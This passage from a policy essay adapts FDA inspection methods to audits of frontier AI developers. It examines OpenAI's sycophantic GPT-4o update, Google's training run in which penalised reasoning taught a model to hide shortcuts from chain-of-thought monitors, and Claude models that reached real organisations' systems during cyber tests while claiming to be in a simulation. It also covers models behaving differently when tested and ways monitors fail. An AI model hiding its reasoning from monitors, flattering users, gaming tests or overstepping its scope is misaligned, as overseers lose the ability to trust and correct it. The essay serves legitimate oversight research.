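| Safety assurance unit | Quality | Approve training runs, releases and major changes, and investigate problems | The system its records point to, or else evaluation and monitoring |
| Computing infrastructure and security | Facilities and equipment | Supply the computers, and protect models, data and test environments | Evaluation and monitoring |
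| Data and outside components | Materials | Check everything that goes into a model, including other companies' data and software | Training |
| Training | Production | Turn the data into a model by a planned and recorded process | Evaluation and monitoring |
| Release settings, safeguards and system cards | Packaging and labeling | Give users the right version, with the right protections and an accurate description | Safety assurance unit |
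| Evaluation and monitoring | Laboratory control | Find out what models can do and how they behave, before and after release | Release settings, safeguards and system cards |

The last column gives the likeliest place to look next. An auditor with evidence that points elsewhere should follow the evidence.

The safety assurance unit needs the authority to block a training run or a release, and it should be independent of the teams that build models. FDA's two-phase review suits this unit well. An auditor would first check the procedures the unit has approved, then its records of problems. Useful records include the past year's decisions, any launches the unit delayed, and its investigations of incidents and staff concerns. FDA expects drug firms to review each product for trends at least once a year, and an auditor could ask for the same review of each model.

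One pattern of failure would be a series of approvals dated after the launches they were supposed to authorise. If the unit's records point to no other problem, the auditor should next examine evaluation and monitoring, where many reports of problems originate. The unit may have few problems on file because it isn't told about them.

In a drug factory, the facilities system stops one product from contaminating another. An AI developer's infrastructure system similarly keeps experiments separate, but it also has to stop models from getting out. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much risk, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. A developer therefore needs security long before it has a product to sell.

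An auditor would want the log of every person and AI agent that had access to the weights, and the list of exceptions to the access rules. The auditor could also watch an engineer try to reach the internet from a test environment that is supposed to be sealed. The system has probably failed if staff repeatedly grant temporary access and nobody withdraws it. The auditor would turn to evaluation and monitoring next, because the tests run on these machines and anyone with too much access could have altered the results or the logs.

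Kasia Chmielinski, a researcher at Harvard, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that oversight should start with training data as "the raw input material to the model". FDA's checks on materials are a good guide. Its inspectors look at whether a firm quarantines ingredients until someone has tested and released them, verifies their source, and confirms suppliers' test results. An AI auditor could pick one dataset, ask where it came from and who cleared it for training, and rerun the company's filter on a sample. The auditor would also need an inventory of outside software and models.

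The system would fail if the developer repeatedly used datasets before anyone had cleared them. The auditor would then examine the training system to find out which models the data went into. FDA requires drug firms to carry out at least one specific identity test on each lot of an ingredient, so a chemist can confirm what is in the drum. This check has no good counterpart for AI data. No single test can confirm that a billion documents contain nothing dangerous, so an AI auditor has to depend more on records of where the data came from.

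For training, the auditor would compare the written plan for a run with its log, and ask for a list of the changes staff made during the run and who approved each one. Repeated unrecorded changes would be a pattern of failure. They would also be a reason to examine evaluation, because the testers may have chosen their tests for the planned model rather than the one the run produced.

Drug firms can validate a process by repeating it, but a frontier developer carries out few training runs at the largest scale, and each one is different. Staff can try a new method on smaller models first, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Auditors should therefore expect weaker evidence about training than FDA expects about production.

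A model with adequate safeguards becomes dangerous if someone releases it without them, just as a sound drug does with the wrong label. An auditor can compare the current settings with those the safety assurance unit approved, and trace a few claims in the system card back to the raw results. FDA inspectors check whether firms reconcile the labels they issue with the labels they use. The counterpart for an AI developer would be to list every route customers can use to reach the model and confirm that the filters cover each one. The auditor should also open an ordinary customer account and send some requests that the filters are meant to block.

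If system cards repeatedly describe tests of an earlier model version than the one on sale, the release system has failed. Auditors then examine the safety assurance unit because it approved those releases and should have noticed the mismatch.

Evaluation and monitoring serve the same purpose as a drug firm's laboratory, before and after release. An auditor would ask for raw transcripts of some evaluations, including runs that staff cancelled or repeated, and for proof that the team tested the released version. The auditor could also follow a few monitoring alerts until someone resolved them.

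According to GMP Insiders' *FDA Rewrites Its Preapproval Inspection Playbook*, the warning signs in FDA's latest instructions for inspections before a drug's approval include substituting passing data for failing data and wrongly invalidating results that are outside the limits. The equivalent in an AI company would be a team that reruns a worrying evaluation until the score falls below the limit and reports only the last run. The company chose its safeguards based on those scores, so the auditor should check release settings next. Similarly, when FDA inspectors find a pattern of unreliable data about a new drug, they consider extending the inspection to drugs already on the market.

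### Models that behave differently when tested

A tablet doesn't react to being tested, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may encourage advanced AI models to behave well during tests and differently in actual use. They add that test results can mislead for other reasons, such as test questions appearing in a model's training data. Careful record-keeping can't correct the results of a flawed evaluation.

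An auditor can check whether an AI company has any evidence that its tests work, just as FDA inspectors check that a laboratory has validated its methods. The company could train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether its evaluation team, unaware of the experiment, detects the problem. It could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or study what happens inside the model as it answers. If the company has tried none of these methods, the auditor can conclude that it can't rely on its tests, even without knowing whether the model is safe.

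*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a related proposal called oversight red-teaming. The company instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its normal oversight catches the attempt.

These methods have limits. A model that staff have trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that developed the same behaviour unnoticed, and comparisons with real use come too late for harm that happens only once. A drug laboratory can check its instruments against a reference sample of known purity, but nobody has a model known to be safe that could serve the same purpose. An auditor could therefore be much more confident in failing an evaluation system than in passing one.

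### Models in use before release

The FDA's powers over a drug depend largely on the company's decision to market it. An AI developer can put a model to work on the developer's own code and experiments months before customers see it, whereas a drug does not operate the machines in its factory.

Bodkin and colleagues report that developers used models such as Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public. Rules that apply only at public release do not cover the risks from models before that point.

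In the FDA's scheme, packaging and labeling come near the end of the process. An AI audit would have to apply the corresponding system much earlier and treat the first internal use of a model as a release. The safety assurance unit would approve that use, someone would limit the files and tools the model can reach, and staff would get a short internal version of the system card. An auditor could ask for three dates: when staff first used the model for real work, when the unit approved that use, and when testers finished the first evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

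Use is hard to distinguish from testing. Staff learn how good a model is partly by giving it real tasks, so a company could describe almost any early use as a test. One workable boundary is the point where the model's output enters something the company keeps, such as its code or training data. But a model could still cause harm during a pure test if the test environment is not secure, so the infrastructure system has to cover everything before that boundary.

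### Models that build and test their successors

The FDA's scheme relies on a firm's systems being separate enough for one to check another. The laboratory can catch a mistake in production because its staff and equipment are different. In an AI company, one model might write the training code, filter the data, grade the evaluations and summarise the results for the safety assurance unit. A flaw in that model could weaken four systems at once.

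Suppose a model introduces a hundred faults into the training code. If an independent reviewer catches 90% of them, ten remain. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and can't recognise these faults, all hundred may remain, even though the company's records will show that it reviewed every change.

The problem already arises in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. A person can approve work without understanding it. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

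An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the controls that a model operates and the model version used for each. The company should qualify a model for such a job before relying on it, as a drug firm does with new equipment. For the most important checks, people should also read some of the raw material themselves. If 1% of evaluation transcripts contain a certain problem, a person has to read about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

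Bodkin and colleagues propose another test, the comprehension audit, which would fit into the training system. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it. They have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. The standard varies with the subject:

- They need a thorough understanding of the design, how it was implemented, and the process that produced it.
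- They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis.
- They do not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry in general understands.

The group must understand all the key aspects between them, so no individual needs to know everything. If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's authority to release models.

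This is a stronger control than a signature because a failed interview stops work. It would also have exposed the problem at Purolea, the drug maker that relied on AI-written procedures without knowing the law. But staff could prepare for the interview even if they did not understand the work when they approved it, and the auditor would see only a sample. People who understand a piece of code can still miss a fault in it. The exemption for root causes is reasonable because staff cannot explain what nobody knows, but it excludes some of the most important questions about how a model will behave.

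### Changes after release

AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that a drug is "a fixed object", while many AI systems keep changing. A developer may adjust a released model, its instructions or its filters many times between annual audits. Customers can also change the model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new tools.

Auditors can examine how the company handles changes, even though they can't examine every change. FDA's approach to medical software is a model. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a developer can agree a change control plan with FDA in advance and then make the planned changes without new approval, although a new use still needs approval. An AI developer's plan could list which changes staff may make freely, which require repeating certain evaluations, and which the safety assurance unit must approve. The auditor would choose some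 changes from the company's systems, rather than from the unit's own files, and check whether staff put each one in the right category.

Small changes can add up to a large one. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes "predicate creep" in medical devices, where FDA clears each device because it resembles an older one, and after several generations the newest has drifted far from the original use. An AI company could likewise make fifty adjustments to a model that each seem too small for new tests. The plan should therefore require staff to compare the current model with the last fully tested version at fixed intervals, however minor the changes seem.

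The developer has much less control over what customers do. It can monitor customers who use the model on the developer's computers, but it generally can't recall weights it has published. An audit of a developer that publishes weights has to examine the decision to publish more closely.

### Which of FDA's rules survive

The generalisation rule applies only partly to AI developers. A frontier developer has fewer major models than many factories have drugs, so auditors could examine how each one is trained and evaluated. The rule still makes sense for shared systems. If the same access controls protect every model's weights, a fault in those controls affects every model. The rule makes less sense for evaluations, since a team that tests chatbots well can still be poor at testing agents that act without supervision. Audit results would also go out of date faster than in a drug factory, because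 the systems change so often.

The follow-up rule holds up best, although there are too few developers to measure how often their systems fail together. Suppose auditors examine six companies once a year for five years and each system fails 10% of the time. In thirty audits, they should expect to find about three failed evaluation systems. If security had also failed in two of those three cases, the 95% confidence interval for how often security fails when evaluations fail would run from 9% to 99%. The auditors couldn't rule out that security fails no more often at companies with poor evaluations than elsewhere. The evidence would be even weaker than this interval suggests, because the thirty audits cover the same six companies repeatedly.

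The best reply is that many of the links in the table don't depend on statistics. If staff trained a model on uncleared data, someone needs to find out what the data did to the model, whatever happens at other companies. Following up is also easier than it is for FDA, because there are so few AI developers that auditors could plausibly examine all six systems at six companies. A failure in one system would determine how deeply they look at the others and in what order.

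This reply is weaker when the suspected link is a shared cause, such as poor management. An auditor who finds bad security and suspects that the same executives have neglected evaluation has little evidence about how often that is true. Skilled auditors are also scarce, so deeper checks in one place will mean shallower checks elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to check the quality of the first auditor's work. This could also help show whether the failures were connected or the first auditor was unusually strict.

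The verdict rule needs the most change. Developers could fairly object that condemning a whole company for one failed system is too crude. The argument that a product depends on every system applies well to some AI failures, since excellent evaluations are no protection if a criminal can steal the weights. It applies less well to an inaccurate system card for a model that poses little danger.

Most of the reply comes from FDA's own practice. The agency reserves the verdict for serious or repeated failures and decides separately what to do about them, as it did with Intas. For an AI developer, the restrictions could depend on which system failed. A failure in evaluation would be a reason to keep new models out of use, including inside the company. If the release system failed, the company might have to withdraw a product or restore its filters but could continue its research. Averaging six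 scores would be worse, because a company could make up for poor security with well-written system cards.

Even under this milder rule, the public might learn very little in the first few years. If each system at an AI developer had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, 88% of developers would fail overall (1 − 0.7⁶), and one with a single failed system would look no better than one with four. Auditors would do better to publish all six results beside the overall verdict, so that a company's progress is visible if it repairs two of four failed systems.

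## Three AI incidents examined with the six-system scheme

The closest we can come to testing the six-system scheme is to apply it to past failures. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, Google described a training error in October 2026, and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Most of what we know about these cases comes from the companies, which explained them after learning what had gone wrong. A fair test must therefore use only what an auditor could have found beforehand.

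### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff finished the rollout on Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as they had expected. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

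OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the company's explanation. In this stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

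Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small trial (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

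Four of the six systems had a fault. The problem began in training, and evaluation missed it. The decision to launch would belong to the safety assurance unit. OpenAI also admitted that it described the changes in too little detail in its release notes, a smaller fault in the release system.

The A/B test may have been even weaker evidence than OpenAI suggested. The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in these tests, and the update had trained the model to earn such ratings. If users reward flattery, it will score well in both training and the test. A good result would then be weak evidence that the training had gone well.

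An auditor who visited OpenAI in March 2025 with a simple checklist would probably have been satisfied. The company had standard evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and A/B tests, so it would have passed every item.

A better checklist could have found the gap, though. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. An auditor could have gone through the behaviours it discourages and asked which release test measures each one and what result would stop a launch. For sycophancy, the answer to both questions was "none". An auditor would need patience to do this, but wouldn't need a theory of how the company's systems are connected.

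A systems auditor could instead have looked for testers' doubts about earlier versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated several times since May 2024, and traced what happened to each one. OpenAI's account suggests that doubts about the model's personality were unlikely to stop a launch. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while OpenAI used those for problems such as deception more to track progress. The auditor might not have thought of flattery, but could have reported that OpenAI would probably release a model even if testers noticed a new kind of bad behaviour.

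That finding would have been useful, but it's hard to know how alarming it would have looked, because OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, a rule blocking launches whenever testers were uneasy would have stopped good updates too.

A sycophancy test that blocked release if the model scored badly would probably have been enough to prevent this incident. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems. The second change matters as much as the first, because without it managers could have dismissed a bad sycophancy score on the grounds that users liked the model, as they did with the testers' doubts.

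### Google's training error

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text, often with a second model's help, to catch plans to cheat. They generally try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, because the model could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. This risk was well known by 2026. OpenAI's researchers had described it in March 2025 in *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for written reasoning).

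*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts (earning a reward without doing the task properly), but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the fault, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

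A monitor that counts suspicious words could be badly misleading. If the 26% rise means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left 11 of the 100 and about 46 of the 126 unmentioned, so unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. The monitor would have shown a 61% improvement over the same period.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the error probably harmed nobody. It matters because a fault in training damaged the evidence that another system, evaluation and monitoring, relies on. An auditor who looked only at monitoring would have seen mentions of shortcuts decline and could reasonably have passed that system. Finding the misdirected penalty first would have shown the auditor that the decline might be a bad sign. Of the three incidents, this one shows most clearly why findings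 in one system should change how an auditor reads another.

A checklist could still have caught the error if it had the right question on it. "Does the company have a rule against penalising written reasoning?" would have been useless, because Google has one. "Has anyone inspected exactly what the grader receives?" would have been much better. (A grader is the program or model that scores responses during training.)

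A similar mistake at Anthropic gives some idea of how much work such a check would take. In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning was exposed to the reward process, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller error of this kind. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch such errors fairly reliably should have taken a couple of person-weeks.

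Redwood suggested reading 100 random samples of the grader's input. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). But the smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 random samples would catch it at most about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood proposed an automated test that changes only the written reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

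Redwood also suggested why the error had recurred, though it called this wild speculation. Many groups may have been building training tasks in parallel, each able to make the same mistake, and nobody may have been directly responsible for preventing it. An auditor can check for this in an afternoon by asking several people who is responsible and seeing whether they give the same name.

A company could pass the check on the grader's input by keeping the reasoning away from the grader, and still be unable to trust what its monitors read. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared models that had learned to exploit faulty rewards with control models on three tasks, and found that a faulty reward can make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The paper also presents a remedy that restored much of the monitors' usefulness and does not require knowing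 in advance what is wrong with the reward.

The error doesn't always do obvious damage, either. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its recent models during training, and it published evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. An auditor who finds this fault in training should therefore check whether the monitors still work before failing the monitoring system. The auditor should also ask which later models learned from the affected model's reasoning, since Redwood warns that they could inherit its habit of leaving things out.

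### Anthropic's models on the open internet

In one common exercise for testing how well a model can break into computers, the model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. In four such exercises, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The same outside partner, a security company called Irregular, had built all four. Anthropic took months to find out:

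- **January 2026:** an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in the first incident.
- **April:** the earliest of the other three incidents took place.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **23 July:** Anthropic began reviewing its tests, and stopped all of its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.
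- **24 July:** Anthropic identified three incidents, which it made public on 30 July.
- **August:** Anthropic found the January incident while gathering records for METR.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could search, but the connection was open. Neither company knew about the open connection until the July review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

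The partner's account, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, helps explain how this could happen. Irregular says that some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, so an open connection would not always look like a mistake. In one exercise, its engineers had given the fictional company a name that matched a real website. They normally check for this, but the site was little known and they missed it. Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involved thousands of simulations.

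Several companies were exposed to the same weakness. Irregular says the exercise with the matching name affected a few of its customers. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web summed up its earlier coverage as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

#### What an audit could have found

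This is the incident that a single control would most clearly have stopped. Someone only had to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each exercise. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic said it believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

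A checklist would have needed careful wording to catch the problem. The answer to "Do the instructions say that there is no internet access?" was yes, and the answer to "Did staff check that the fictional company's name was not in use?" seems to have been yes too. An auditor would have found the fault only by asking both Irregular and Anthropic whether anyone had tested the connection.

Reading transcripts would probably not have helped. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them led to the three incidents it found. An auditor who read 300 runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary monitoring tools work poorly here because even a legitimate exercise looks like an attack. The open connection would have been far easier to find, since it was presumably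 there in every run of the affected exercises.

A systems auditor would have had good reason to look at outside partners. In April 2026, Anthropic began a large effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An auditor would have found the gap by asking for a list of every place where an unreleased model was running and comparing it with the list of places that the security team had improved.

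The six-system scheme doesn't make that step as obvious as it should. Irregular supplied a test environment, which belongs to the infrastructure system, while the system for data and outside components covers what goes into a model. An auditor could easily assume that a colleague was covering Irregular under another heading. FDA's medical device program has a separate area for outsourcing and purchasing, and the agency's drug inspectors examine contract laboratories directly. The AI scheme needs something similar, and the simplest change would be to extend the system for data and outside components to every supplier that handles a model.

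The auditor would also have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's case shows why a second layer matters. Its models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so checking that it was sealed would not have been enough.

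#### From an operational failure to a problem with the models

Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements largely at face value.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Staff reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved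 within the permitted scope.

In July, an auditor following the scheme would have moved from infrastructure to evaluation and monitoring, because faulty infrastructure can make test results unreliable. This would have been the right move, though not quite for that reason. The open connection had not made the earlier evaluations of the models' behaviour unreliable, but the incidents exposed a separate weakness in those evaluations.

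It is less clear whether training was also at fault. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for problems such as rewarding cheating, and later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. It also trained an experimental model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to attack outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less. But when Anthropic examined the training of the models in the real incidents, it found no single root cause, and the biased reasoning had not become more common as training went on. An auditor could justifiably fail the process for checking training tasks, but not on the grounds that it caused the intrusions.

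The incident also overlaps with Google's error. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the main incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about being in a simulation led them to treat its actions as causing no real harm. Google's model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, but extensive written reasoning can also mislead a monitor.

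### Does the scheme only work in hindsight?

Sorting a known failure into six categories is easy. A critic could say that the scheme only renames causes the companies had already found, and that any other set of categories would have worked as well. The scheme's suggestions about which system to examine next were also written after all three incidents, so knowledge of what happened could have influenced them.

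A stricter test is to start with a weakness an auditor could have found before the incident, apply the scheme mechanically, and see whether the next system it points to had a fault.

| Company | Weakness an auditor could have found | Next system in the scheme | Was there a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release test for sycophancy (evaluation and monitoring) | Release settings, safeguards and system cards | Only a minor one, in the release notes |
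| Google | A penalty on written reasoning (training) | Evaluation and monitoring | Yes |
| Anthropic | Faulty training tasks (training) | Evaluation and monitoring | Yes |
| Anthropic | Doubts about its tests of model behaviour (evaluation and monitoring) | Release settings, safeguards and system cards | Arguable |

The scheme does poorly on the OpenAI incident. The serious fault was in the decision to launch, but the follow-up rule would have led the auditor to look elsewhere. The auditor would still have examined that decision because of the scheme's fixed coverage, which emphasizes the safety assurance unit as FDA emphasizes the quality system.

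The last row suggests that the scheme may be too flexible. The Claude models in the tests were running without the safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on released models. The scheme identified the right system only if giving such a model to an outside partner counts as a release. Either reading of "release" is defensible, and nobody had chosen one in advance.

Chance could also explain much of the success. At least three of the six systems had faults at OpenAI, and the same is true of Anthropic if its supplier counts under outside components. An auditor who picked two systems at random would have an 80% chance of including at least one faulty system if three were faulty, and a 60% chance if two were, as in Google's case. The auditor would therefore find a fault in all three cases about 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6), so three successes are weak evidence that the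 scheme's directions help auditors find faults.

The choice of cases makes this worse, because these companies all had incidents and described them in public. Other companies may have had the same weaknesses without any incident, and an auditor who raised the alarm at all of them would often have been wrong. Redwood argued that Anthropic's training errors showed inadequate processes, but it did not consider them representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work in general, since keeping written reasoning useful for monitoring had not been one of the company's top priorities.

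A review by METR provides some better evidence that an outsider can find the right system in advance. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's tests of the model's behaviour were. METR thought that models might notice they were being tested, which would weaken the results. Four months later, Anthropic discovered that its tests had missed serious misbehaviour.

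METR had identified the right system, although not the exact fault. It was worried about models that behave well because they recognise a test, but in July models behaved badly and said they were in a simulation. Its main disagreement also didn't mention partners or internet connections. Identifying the system but not the fault seems a realistic aim for a systems audit, which might tell a company that its tests could miss serious misbehaviour without saying what kind. METR did this by reading Anthropic's evidence closely and didn't need the six-system scheme.

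Checklists could have helped in all three incidents, because each had a fairly easy control that would probably have stopped it: a sycophancy test that could block a launch, an inspection of the grader's input, and an attempt to reach the internet from inside the test. All three belong on any future checklist. But a company could write hundreds of equally sensible controls, and nothing before April 2025 showed that a sycophancy test was the one OpenAI needed most. The systems approach might help identify which part of a company most needs new controls, and researchers could test whether it does.

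Researchers could collect the pre-launch files from, say, ten model updates, including one that the company later withdrew. They would give some auditors a checklist and others the six-system scheme. Without knowing which update had failed, each auditor would name the riskiest update and the system most likely to be at fault. An auditor who guessed would pick the right update 10% of the time, so the researchers would need many auditors and several sets of files to tell skill from luck. They would also need companies to share files from successful launches, which companies have had little reason to publish.

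## The 2026 proposal to audit frontier AI companies as wholes

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a much fuller plan for auditing whole AI companies. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are natural candidates to carry out the audits they recommend.

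Brundage and colleagues want outside experts with access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and sabotage, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would mainly assess the company as a whole, as in the six-system scheme.

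### Four ways to misjudge a company

An auditor who assesses one part of a company correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

The auditor may see only the safest product. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including early test versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose it has 20 versions and one lacks proper safeguards. An auditor who picks three at random has a 15% chance of including that one, but an auditor who lets the company choose its best three will probably miss it. FDA's instruction to consider difficult products first would help.

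The company may also change the settings around a model after the audit, which is called configuration drift. An auditor might test a chatbot in March, and in April the company might loosen a filter and let it search the web. This would change the risk even though the model is the same one the auditor tested. Some changes are hard to see from outside. Evaluators have found that companies sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model without telling anyone when their computers are overloaded.

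Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A criminal can divide an attack into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts. The filter may be right to allow each request, so an auditor who tests only the filter will find nothing wrong. Researchers have demonstrated this method, and people have since used it. Similarly, when an OpenAI update made its model flatter users, each change to the training had looked beneficial by itself. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

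A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

These errors show a risk in FDA's generalisation rule, under which inspectors extend a finding about a system to every product that uses it. The rule is sound only if the products share the system. For example, a finding that a filter works on the public chatbot applies to an internal coding tool only if the tool's traffic passes through that filter. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list such assumptions so that readers can see what would make the conclusion wrong.

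### Models, hardware and governance

To avoid abstraction errors, the lead auditor would look at a company through three "lenses". The first covers models and the systems around them, such as filters and user authentication. The second covers the company's computing hardware, including its quantity and uses. The third covers governance, meaning the company's culture and how it makes decisions, responds to incidents and assigns responsibility.

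The hardware lens adds the most to the six-system scheme, which has auditors check that computers are secure but not that the company can account for their use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company's records explain 65 million, the remaining 7 million could run almost 10,000 chips all month. Some chips were probably idle or broken, but the missing hours could also have gone to a training run that nobody told the auditor about. Drug firms reconcile their labels in a similar way, but the check is technically difficult for AI, and Brundage and colleagues expect less intensive audits to rely on the company's own account of how it used its chips.

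Examining a company's governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else, because it matters who wrote a document and what they stood to gain. Governance gaps, such as the lack of a policy on internal use of models, may also provide "vital clues to gaps in risk mitigation at a system level". FDA inspectors start with a drug firm's quality system for much the same reason.

Auditors who find bad governance have good reason to look for technical faults, but governance that looks good on paper is weak evidence that there are none. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers used them.

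### Four levels of confidence

Audits differ greatly in how much confidence they can give, and the public may not notice. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring more time and access than the one below. Their cost estimates are very rough, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
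|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of models' inner workings; safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
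| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

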